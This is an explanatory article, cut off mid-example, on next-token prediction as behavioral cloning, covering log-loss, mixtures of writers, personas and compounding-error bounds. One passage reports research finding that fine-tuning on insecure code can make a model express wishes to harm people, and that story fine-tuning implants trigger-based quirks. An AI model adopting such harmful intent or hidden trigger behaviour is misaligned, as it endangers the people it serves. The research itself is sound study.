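# Next-Token Prediction as Behavioral Cloning, and Where the Analogy Breaks

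## What are next-token prediction and behavioral cloning?

Next-token prediction is the training method behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers adjust a neural network until it gives high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of human-written text, given the text before it. Behavioral cloning comes from robotics. Engineers record what a person does in a series of situations and fit a model that maps each situation to the person's response. Many researchers now treat next-token prediction as a form of behavioral cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, classes most language-model training as imitation learning and calls behavioral cloning the equivalent method for sequences of decisions. If that is right, much of what roboticists know about behavioral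 cloning, including how it fails, should also hold for language models.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in its worked example. The tokens before a given position are its prefix. For any prefix, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. If the prefix is "The quick brown fox", a well-trained model gives its highest probability to "jumps". The model is therefore a conditional distribution, written p(next token | prefix), where the bar means "given".

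Working one token at a time does not restrict what a model can express. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out, any probability distribution over whole texts splits into a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of H tokens:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_H) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_H | all earlier tokens)

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicted a text, and the usual choice is the log-loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Take the sentence "Dogs bark." as three tokens, and suppose that a half-trained model gives them these probabilities (the logarithms are natural ones):

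| Prefix | Next token in the text | Model's probability | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Dogs | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Dogs | bark | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Dogs bark | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 5.99, which is minus the logarithm of 0.0025, the product of the three probabilities. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole sentence, which statisticians call maximum-likelihood training. Some papers report the sum; others, such as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), average over the tokens, which here gives 2.00. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, but the loss grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero, so a model does very badly if it gives almost no probability to a token the writer used.

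The first column of the table contains only the writer's text. Even if the model had given "sleep" a higher probability than "bark" after "Dogs", the prefix for the third token would still be "Dogs bark". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes it as the implicit standard for current language models. It is also fast because the whole text goes into the network at once, a mask blocks each position from the tokens after it, and one pass gives the predictions at every position.

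When a model generates new text, there is no writer's text to supply the prefix. In sampling, the computer draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats. After "Dogs", the model in the table would produce "bark" about one time in four. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token. With either procedure, the prefix soon contains the model's own output, which never happens under pure teacher forcing.

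### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a very large and mixed collection of text, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

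The first of those later stages is usually supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers pick examples of the behavior they want, often questions with good answers, and continue training with the same loss. Fahes and colleagues give one formula for both stages, which covers every token in pretraining but only the answer's tokens in fine-tuning, where the question serves only as a prefix.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts instead of recorded text. The model writes a response, a reward measures how good it is, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical answer. Lambert describes SFT as updating each token, and RL from human feedback as tuning whole responses, with signals about which responses to avoid. Pretraining and SFT have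 no such signal, only text that somebody produced. The comparison with behavioral cloning concerns these two stages.

### Imitating a demonstrator

Reinforcement learning also supplies the vocabulary for describing imitation. Its basic object is the Markov decision process, a formal model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses the standard version, which can be illustrated with driving a car. The state is the situation at one moment, such as where the car is and how the road bends. The action is what the agent chooses, here a steering direction. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that, given these two, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier.) The reward is a number for each step, such as one point if the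 car is on the road. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode.

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

In imitation learning, the learner never observes a reward. It gets trajectories from a demonstrator, the person or system whose behavior it should copy, and aims to earn about as much reward as the demonstrator does. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", which can mislead because the demonstrator may not be good at the task. Foster and colleagues, for example, allow the expert to be any policy at all. If the demonstrator is a careless driver, a faithful clone will be careless in the same way.

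Behavioral cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It breaks the trajectories up into pairs, each consisting of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took there, and fits a policy π to the pairs by supervised learning, much as one would fit a classifier to labeled photographs. In the log-loss version, training looks for the policy that minimizes

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs (s, a).

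If a driver steered gently left in a bend and the policy gives that action a probability of 0.6, the state-action pair adds 0.51 to the loss. A simpler version of the loss counts the steps at which the policy and the demonstrator choose different actions. The formula also applies to tasks other than driving and to demonstrators that aren't human. *LM-GRASP* (2026) applies it to ordering jobs. The state is the sequence of jobs so far, the action is choosing the next job, and the demonstrator is a search procedure that has already found good orderings.

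The classic case of behavioral cloning in driving is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a modified Chevrolet van. In *ALVINN* (1988), which researchers commonly cite for imitation learning, he trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, not on a person's driving. The correct output for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. He hoped to train the network on a person's driving later.

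He had done it by 1990. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), had a person drive the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on board. The input was the latest camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and the target was the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. Thirty output units covered the range from sharp left to sharp right. After about five minutes the network could drive on its own, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, and on parts of the road where it had not trained. (Pomerleau also added altered copies of each image, with corrected steering, so that the network could recover if the van drifted from the center of the road.)

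In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained the thirty outputs to form a hill of activation around the correct direction, and he interpreted the hill as a probability distribution over directions. The network is very nearly a policy as defined above, since it takes in an image and outputs probabilities for actions. An image is not quite a state, though, because it leaves out whatever the camera cannot capture. The environment returns an observation to the agent, and practical cloning often uses that observation, or the history of observations, in place of the state in the formula.

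### How far is a clone from its original?

Comparing a clone with its demonstrator means comparing two probability distributions, and the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same possible outcomes x it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ], summed over all x.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The sum is weighted by p, so the order of the arguments matters. With the demonstrator first and the clone second (forward KL), the divergence is large when the demonstrator often does something that the clone gives little probability. With the clone first (reverse KL), it is large when the clone often does something that the demonstrator rarely does.

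A fork in the road illustrates the difference between forward and reverse KL. Pomerleau reported in 1988 that his network could output two widely separated directions at a fork, one for each branch, so that the steering command swung between them. At some fork, a driver might go left 49 percent of the time, right 49 percent, and straight ahead onto the grass 2 percent. One clone gives each option a probability of one third, for a forward KL of 0.32 and a reverse KL of 0.68. Another goes left 98 percent of the time and gives 1 percent to each of the other options, for a forward KL of 1.58 and a reverse KL of 0.63. The first clone is far better by forward KL, although it drives onto the grass a third of the time. The second is slightly better by reverse KL, although it almost never goes right.

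Behavioral cloning minimizes forward KL. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which cloned players of language games, gives forward KL as the loss. Minimizing log-loss leads to the same policy, because on average the two differ only by the demonstrator's entropy, which doesn't depend on the clone. Examples of what the demonstrator did are enough to minimize forward KL, whereas reverse KL requires the probability that the demonstrator would have given to the clone's actions, which recordings don't normally include.

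Theorists often prefer the Hellinger distance because it stays the same when p and q are swapped and is finite even when an outcome has zero probability under one distribution but not the other. Its square is the sum over all x of (√p(x) − √q(x))².

The log-loss for "Dogs bark." and the log-loss for a bend in the road are the same calculation with different variable names. In both cases, training raises the probability of what a person did next in a recorded situation, so Rohatgi and colleagues class next-token prediction as a special case of behavioral cloning. Pomerleau, however, recorded the road with a camera and the driver's decision from the steering wheel, so he could tell the two apart. A page of text is a single stream of tokens, from many kinds of writers, with nothing to separate what the writer decided from what the world supplied. This leaves open whether a language model is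 a clone of human writers.

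## In what exact sense does training on text clone its writers?

A text doesn't separate states from actions, so treating next-token prediction as behavioral cloning requires deciding which parts are which. Foster and colleagues and Rohatgi and colleagues make the same choice, and under that choice the two training objectives are identical. But they are identical for any collection of text, so this alone implies very little about the writers.

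### Writing as a decision process

Rohatgi and colleagues call their construction the autoregressive Markov decision process. "Autoregressive" means that each output becomes part of the next input. The construction matches the parts of a driving problem to the parts of a text as follows.

| | Driving | Text |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position of the car and shape of the road | The prefix |
| Action | A steering direction | The next token |
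| Transition | The car moves and the road ahead changes | The token joins the end of the prefix |
| Demonstrator | The driver | The corpus distribution |

The corpus distribution is the probability of each next token given the prefix, taken over all the writers and sources in the training text. In "Dogs bark.", the first state is the empty prefix and the action is "Dogs". The second state is "Dogs" and the action is "bark". The third state is "Dogs bark" and the action is the full stop. If the text answers a prompt, the prompt is the first state.

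Adding a given token to a given prefix always has the same result, so transitions are deterministic, unlike in driving, where a car may skid. The state also contains every earlier state and action, so the Markov condition holds automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues call this property accretive.

A policy for this process only has to give each token a probability after each prefix, so every language model is such a policy. Sampling from the model runs the policy, and teacher forcing trains it only in states that occur in the recorded texts.

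### From the cloning loss to the log-loss

Take one recorded trajectory with states s₁, …, s_H and actions a₁, …, a_H. The probability that a policy π would produce it is a product in which the environment and the policy take turns:

P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(s_H | s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) × π(a_H | s_H)

Minus the logarithm of this product is a sum of three parts:

− log P(s₁) − Σ log P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h) − Σ log π(a_h | s_h)

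The first two parts describe the environment and don't contain π, so they are the same for every policy, and dropping them doesn't change which policy is best. The third part is the behavioral cloning loss. Foster and colleagues use this argument to show that cloning with log-loss is maximum-likelihood training on whole trajectories. The argument holds even for driving a car, where nobody knows the transition probabilities.

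For text the environment's part is simpler still. Every transition has probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the second part vanishes. If the text starts from an empty prefix, the first part vanishes too. Each state s_h is the prefix a₁, …, a_{h−1}, and putting this into the third part gives

L(π) = − Σ log π(a_h | a₁, …, a_{h−1}),

which is the log-loss of next-token prediction. For "Dogs bark." both formulas give 5.99. If there is a prompt, it appears behind the bar in every term but has no terms of its own, as in supervised fine-tuning.

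### A demonstrator for any text

The last row of the table needs more care than the others. By the chain rule, any probability distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities, so every such distribution defines a policy. Foster and colleagues note that the demonstrator in this process can therefore have any conditional distribution over sequences. The "demonstrator" is the policy that would have produced the same texts with the same probabilities as whatever actually produced the corpus, whether or not any person ever followed it.

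If a laboratory assistant rolls a fair die ten thousand times and writes down the results, a model that learns this record perfectly gives each of the six digits a probability of one sixth. Formally, it has cloned a demonstrator who picks digits at random, although the assistant only copied what the die showed. The chain rule can also factor the probability of a text in any order, so an engineer could train a model to predict each token from the tokens that come after it. That model would be a behavioral clone of a demonstrator who writes every text from the last word to the first.

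If a gust of wind pushes the van sideways, the gust belongs to the transition, and the cloning loss doesn't train the policy to predict it. The transition rule for text is deterministic, so the policy has to account for all the uncertainty about the next token, whether it comes from a writer's decision, the weather or a die. Real corpora contain plenty of text that depends on things other than a writer's decisions. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that some training text comes from automated processes with no intention behind them.

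The formal result is still useful because theorems about behavioral cloning that hold for any demonstrator apply unchanged to text, including theorems on how errors grow with the text's length. The result leaves open who or what the demonstrator is when the corpus has millions of writers.

### Many writers, one policy

Suppose that each document has one writer, that writer w produces a share P(w) of the documents, and that each writer follows a policy π_w. The probability that a document is by w and begins with a certain prefix is P(w) × P(prefix | w). Dividing by the total over all writers gives the probability that w is the writer, given the prefix:

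P(w | prefix) = P(w) × P(prefix | w) / Σ P(v) × P(prefix | v), summed over all writers v

This is Bayes' rule. The corpus distribution for the next token is then

p(next token | prefix) = Σ P(w | prefix) × π_w(next token | prefix), summed over all writers w

The resulting policy is a weighted average of the writers' policies, with weights that change with every token of the prefix. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) applies the same formula to conversations, replacing the writer with the speaker's hidden state (emotions, beliefs, goals). In that version, one person counts as several writers, because the same person writes differently when angry.

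A small example shows what a model learns from such a corpus. One writer always uses British spelling and has written 70 percent of the documents. Another always uses American spelling and has written 30 percent. They write alike in every other way. Before any telling word has appeared, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so a perfect clone of the corpus writes "colour" with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Once "colour" is in the prefix, the weight of the British writer is

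0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 1,

and the model then writes "harbour" with certainty. If it happened to write "color" first, it would go on to "harbor".

Compare this with a cloner that has no memory of the prefix and only knows that 70 percent of spellings are British. For texts with two such words, the probabilities are:

| | Both British | Both American | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
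| Clone that uses the prefix | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cloner without memory | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The clone without memory behaves like an average of the two writers, and 42 percent of its texts mix spellings, which no text in the corpus does. The clone that uses the prefix never mixes spellings within a text. It still differs from both writers, because it uses "colour" in some texts and "color" in others. It behaves as if one of the two writers, picked at random, wrote each text.

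The cloner that uses the prefix has an average log-loss of 0.61 on the first spelling and zero on every later one. The cloner without memory averages 0.61 on every spelling, so its total loss is ten times as high in a text with ten such words. Next-token training thus rewards a model for whatever it can infer about the writer from the prefix, even though the documents aren't labeled by author.

The example also fits a result that Rohatgi and colleagues use to connect text with imitation learning. Across all ways of scoring whole texts between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap between the demonstrator's average score and the clone's equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each text. For the corpus and the cloner without memory, this distance is 0.42, and the gap reaches it when texts with consistent spelling score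 1 and mixed ones score 0. Imitating the demonstrator under every possible reward therefore requires matching the whole distribution of texts, not just the frequency of each word.

Real writers are less consistent. If each of the two used the other's spelling 5 percent of the time, one British spelling would raise the British writer's weight from 0.7 to 0.98, and a second would raise it to 0.999. A document can also have several authors. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (Nielsen, Kirov and Roark, 2023) reports that one version of the Wikipedia article on air locks contained both "vapor" and "vapour", which had been added in edits years apart.

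To measure how consistent such texts are, Nielsen and colleagues took 1,706 words with two spellings and counted every pair of them that appeared in the same string of text. In C4, a large English collection from the web, 74.6 percent of the pairs were both American, 14.7 percent both British and 10.8 percent mixed. About 80 percent of the words in those pairs were American, so writers who drew each spelling independently would have mixed them in about 32 percent of pairs. Real text is much closer to the two consistent writers than to the average one, but it still sometimes mixes spellings.

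One test of whether models stay consistent with a writer's spelling used GPT-2, a next-token model that OpenAI released in 2019, and sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, harbour, and tree." After a British word, GPT-2 gave the British spelling of the next word 64 percent of the probability that it divided between the two spellings. In an open version of GPT-2's training text, the figure was 66 percent for neighboring words. With ten neutral words in between, GPT-2 fell to 51 percent, while the figure for the training text was 72 percent. GPT-2 closely matched the training text over a short distance but lost track of the writer's spelling over a longer one. The sentences were artificial, mentioning words without using them, and GPT-2 is tiny beside current models, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between the model and its training text.

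More recent models still lean towards American English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms across six pretraining corpora. American spellings made up between 73 percent (Wikipedia) and 87 percent (a collection of books) of the total. All ten model checkpoints tested predicted the American form more easily than its British counterpart in the same context, and the models usually produced American English when the prompt simply asked for English. The mixture formula predicts this, since without evidence about the writer the weights are just the shares in the corpus. Asking for British English reduced the American preference but did not always remove it, which the formula explains less well, because such a request should shift almost all the weight to British writers. Imperfect learning could explain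 the remaining preference, and so could later training, because all 21 fine-tuning and feedback datasets in their audit also favored American forms.

### Language models as models of agents

The formula describes only what a perfect clone outputs, so a network could in principle produce the right probabilities without representing a writer at all. Andreas makes the stronger claim that current models do represent the writer, in a narrow sense. He argues that while predicting the next word, a model sometimes forms approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the prefix, and that these representations influence what the model writes much as an author's intentions influence what the author writes.

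Andreas illustrated the claim with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, another third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network on them without any information about authorship. Of the articles he then sampled from the network, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believed both, close to the equal thirds of the corpus. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98 percent accuracy on new articles. The classifier shows only that the information is there, but Andreas also found evidence that the network uses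 it. When he started the network from the average internal state of A articles, 89 percent of what it generated was of type A.

In Andreas's view, the network as a whole is clearly not an agent. It contradicts itself from one sample to the next, as the encyclopedia does, but it can act like a particular author once something determines which one. In ordinary sampling, the text itself determines the author. A human writer has beliefs before starting to write, whereas a language model starts with no commitments and acquires them token by token. If a model happens to write that some fact is the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a plausible continuation has to come from someone who believes they are. In the spelling example, randomly drawing "colour" instead of "color" constrains the author in the same way.

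The encyclopedia has only three types of author, and real people don't write lists of propositions, so Andreas cites earlier experiments as evidence from natural text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable. That unit predicted the reviewers' star ratings, reduced to good or bad, with 92 percent accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating. Holding the unit at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested models on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 percent of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20 percent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None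 of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so a natural reading under the mixture formula is that they shifted weight between kinds of writers. Even with the best prompt, 42 percent of answers were wrong. Andreas concludes that these experiments show limited sets of beliefs and goals, useful for particular tasks, and no general representation of a person.

Later work calls the hypothetical writer a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. A formal letter and a joke to a friend can come from the same persona, as long as the person's values stay consistent. This definition is stricter than Andreas's, which only requires an author to be consistent within one document. Some evidence suggests that networks form such representations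 early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to particular character traits, and found them within the first 0.22 percent of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. The same directions could still steer the model's behavior after fine-tuning. The study covered only four traits, so it provides little evidence about how much of a writer a model captures.

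Kang and colleagues tested the mixture account by comparing how predictable a model finds human replies and its own. If a model has learned the distribution of human replies, the two should be about equally predictable to it. They compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. For the pretrained models, human replies and the model's own were almost equally predictable. For the tuned versions, the model's own replies were very predictable and human replies much less so. A good clone should show equal predictability, but equality doesn't prove that a model is a good clone, because two different distributions can have the same average predictability. The contrast between each pretrained model and its tuned version is still informative. They conclude that instruction tuning largely removes the link between the context and the speaker's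 personality, so the tuned model keeps one voice whoever has been talking.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that developers get from a mixture of writers to one assistant in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond in that way. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code, with no other harmful examples, can lead it to express a wish to harm people, since people who plant flaws in code are more likely to hold such wishes. The effect disappears if the prompt in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code, as the account predicts, because obeying a request is no evidence of malice. The reasoning resembles Bayes'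 rule for writers, but the formula above describes how a fixed model's predictions change with the prefix, whereas here the training changes the model. Marks and colleagues say that they are unsure how complete the account is.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters. Some of the characters' traits then appeared in the Assistant, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. Many were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, which are unlikely to belong to any coherent persona from pretraining. So a model may combine traits of many people into a character unlike any of them. The mixture formula doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a perfect clone on text like the corpus, and neither fine-tuning on stories nor an assistant's conversations meet that condition.

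### Three assumptions

Next-token prediction is formally identical to behavioral cloning whether the training text is a novel or a record of die rolls. Three more conditions would have to hold for a language model to be a clone of its writers in the way that Pomerleau's network was a clone of the human driver.

1. The tokens are the choices. The writer decides on one token after another, as a driver decides on one steering direction after another, and doesn't settle on a whole sentence or argument that then takes many tokens to write down.
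2. All the tokens are the writer's. None of them is a quotation, a measurement or another person's reply, which in driving would belong to the environment.
3. The writer saw only the prefix. Everything that influenced the next token, including what the writer knew, saw and intended, is already on the page.

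## Do small errors grow as the model writes?

During training, teacher forcing gives the model a human-written prefix at every step, but when the model generates text it has to continue its own tokens, including any bad ones. An early mistake can therefore lead to a state unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Roboticists call this compounding error. Their standard example is a self-driving car that drifts slightly from the center of its lane, receives camera images that the human driver never produced, steers worse, and leaves the road. In language models the problem is usually called exposure bias, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) attributes it to this mismatch between training and generation.

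### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis. Suppose a clone disagrees with the demonstrator at a fraction ε of steps, measured in the states the demonstrator visits, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Over an episode of H steps, the clone's total loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as H²ε.

A classifier that labels H unrelated photographs makes Hε mistakes on average, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. A clone's mistakes, however, can change the states it sees next. Until its first mistake, the clone goes through the same states as the demonstrator, so the chance that it makes a mistake during the episode is at most Hε. After that, it may be in states where its training gives no guarantee about its error rate, and it may make a mistake at each of up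 to H remaining steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most H × Hε, or H²ε.

Errors can grow quadratically with the length of the text. Suppose a demonstrator writes the letter A a hundred times, and a clone copies the previous letter but swaps A and B with probability 0.001. If the clone is always given the correct previous letter, as in teacher forcing, it makes 0.1 mistakes per hundred letters on average. When it runs on its own output, one slip makes every later letter wrong until another slip reverses it, and the average rises to 4.7. This average follows a formula from a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to show that quadratic growth can occur.

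### The 37 percent argument

Critics of language models, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, often make a simpler version of this argument. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) expresses it as a formula. If each token is wrong with probability ε, a text of H tokens contains no errors with probability (1 − ε)^H. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors, and a text of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000.

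The arithmetic is correct, but it describes real text only under strong assumptions. Multiplying the same probability H times assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every position, whatever the model has already written. The calculation also counts a text as a failure after one wrong token, even if later tokens could repair it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version also assumes a single correct answer for each prompt, which is roughly true for copying a phone number but not for writing a story, which can continue well in thousands of ways.

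The number of bad tokens depends heavily on whether the model can recover from an error. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 per token, and each token after that has a 10 percent chance of putting the text back on track. On average, about 10 tokens in a text of 1,000 will be bad. If the model can never recover, the average is 368. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that a model that makes such errors may still have learned a good policy, in which case a separate program could check the output, go back to the mistake and try again.

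The calculation also keeps ε at 0.1 percent however long the texts are. A model that trains on longer texts has more tokens to learn from, so its error rate per token may fall as H rises. Foster and colleagues worked out whether it falls fast enough in an idealized case of cloning.

### Cloning without a penalty for length

The older analysis bounds the average error per step and then multiplies by H to cover the whole episode. Foster and colleagues bound the error on the whole episode directly, which they can do because log-loss cloning is maximum-likelihood training on whole trajectories. Let Π be a finite class of policies, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of recorded trajectories. If one of the policies is exactly the demonstrator's, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone satisfies

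D²(clone, demonstrator) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole trajectories. The horizon H doesn't appear. With a million policies, 10,000 recorded texts and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000.

To see why the factor of H disappears, consider a demonstrator who always chooses the same action in the same state. We can check whether the clone agrees with the demonstrator at each state, either while the demonstrator chooses the actions or while the clone does. The probability of at least one disagreement is the same in both cases, because the states are identical until the first disagreement. So a clone that rarely disagrees anywhere in a human trajectory also rarely disagrees anywhere in its own. A trajectory without disagreement earns exactly the demonstrator's reward, and a trajectory with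 one can lose at most the whole reward, however long it is.

If a grader scores each whole text between 0 and 1, then by the numbers above, the clone's average score is at most 0.015 below the demonstrator's. If the same guarantee holds for texts ten times as long, the error rate per token must be about ten times lower, which the 37 percent argument doesn't take into account.

The guarantee is weaker for random demonstrators, such as writers, who don't always choose the same token after the same prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the gap in average score is then at most D, which is 0.06 in the example, rather than a multiple of D². This limit still doesn't depend on H. But if the score is a sum over tokens, such as one point for each sentence without a mistake, length matters again. Foster and colleagues show that the number of texts needed to keep the total shortfall below a fixed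 amount can then grow with H², and that no method can avoid this in general.

The size of the class also has to stay the same as H grows. This is plausible for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they use the same weights at every position. If a class has a separate policy for each step, log |Π| is proportional to H, so the numerator grows with the horizon.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks as demonstrators. They recorded each demonstrator's behavior and trained a clone with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, so the policy class always contained the demonstrator. In Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator always averaged 1. The gap between the clone's reward and the demonstrator's hardly changed.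 In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank slightly with longer episodes, perhaps because they contained more data.

In their language experiment, by contrast, the clone's shortfall grew with H when the number of training strings was fixed. The demonstrator was a small version of GPT-2 that had learned to close a string of open brackets in the correct order, and the clone earned a reward of 1 if its whole string was valid. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the task, because longer strings require a more complex policy. In support, they show that a measure of the size of the demonstrator's weights also rose with H. That measure is indirect, and closing brackets is very different from writing prose, so the experiments support horizon-free cloning better for walking and games than for text.

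Foster and colleagues accept that cloned policies are often unstable in practice. They cite a 2024 paper by Block and others, *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, which links growing errors in cloning and text generation to the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. The noise arises because each update uses a small random batch of data. Their theorem doesn't rule out this instability, because it concerns the policy with the lowest loss, and a real training run may end with a different one.

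### When no model fits exactly

No real class of models contains the exact distribution of text on the internet. This is misspecification, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that it brings the horizon back. They compare the model that training selects with the best model in the class:

D²(selected model, corpus) ≤ C × D²(best model in the class, corpus) + a term that vanishes as n grows

C is called the approximation factor. For next-token prediction with log-loss, C can be at least proportional to H, even when every model in the class gives reasonable probabilities to every token. If some models give zero probability to tokens that occur, C can be infinite.

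Log-loss can pick the wrong model. Suppose that one text in a thousand is gibberish, such as a corrupted file. Model A writes ordinary texts perfectly but gives each gibberish token 100 times too little probability. Model B predicts gibberish perfectly but starts ordinary texts with the wrong token 60 percent of the time. A is the better writer. Compared with a perfect model, A's loss is higher by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) on each gibberish token, and B's is higher by 0.92 on each ordinary text. B therefore has the lower average loss if gibberish texts average more than about 200 tokens.

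| Length of each text | A's average extra loss | B's average extra loss | Model that training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.46 | 0.92 | A |
| 1,000 tokens | 4.6 | 0.92 | B |

With long texts, one document in a thousand decides the outcome, because A's loss on it adds up over every token. Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee for log-loss contains the same quantity, H log W, where H is the text's length in tokens and W is the largest factor by which a model in the class underestimates a true probability. If they know the true probabilities, they can remove W by mixing those probabilities into the model's before taking the logarithm, but the factor of H remains.

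Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training objective that adds up separate losses for each token can guarantee a C that grows more slowly than H. They call this limit the next-token prediction barrier. However, the proof uses a narrow example, a class of models that, unlike a transformer, has a separate policy for each step. The best model in that class is already within 2^−H of the truth, about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 tokens, so a model a hundred times worse would still be almost perfect. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect large errors from real models.

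The training data contain enough information to avoid this growth. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares each candidate model with every rival on whole texts. It converts the ratio of their probabilities into a number between −1 and 1, so a single gibberish text counts for little, and in the example it would select A at any length. Its C is a constant that doesn't depend on H. But finding the candidate that does best against its strongest rival requires a nested search, which is impractical for large networks.

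Rohatgi and colleagues then looked for a method that needs less compute, using a simplified class of models that have fixed features and learn only how to weight them. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of H, under the standard cryptographic assumption that a computer can't efficiently recover a hidden parity rule from noisy examples. An efficient method with C around √H could still exist. For a vocabulary of just two tokens, they constructed an algorithm that learns K tokens at a time and reduces C to H/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

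### Errors that are there from the start

These analyses concern what happens to a next-token predictor over many steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can also prevent a model from learning accurate predictions to begin with. They tested this on graphs in which several separate paths lead away from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then the center and a goal at the end of one path, and the model has to give the path from the center to the goal.

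For example, the links might be 9→22, 3→7, 7→41 and 3→9, with start 3 and goal 22. The answer is 3, 9, 22. Once the prefix contains "3, 9", the model only has to find the link that begins with 9. After "3" alone, though, it has to choose between 7 and 9 by tracing the path back from 22.

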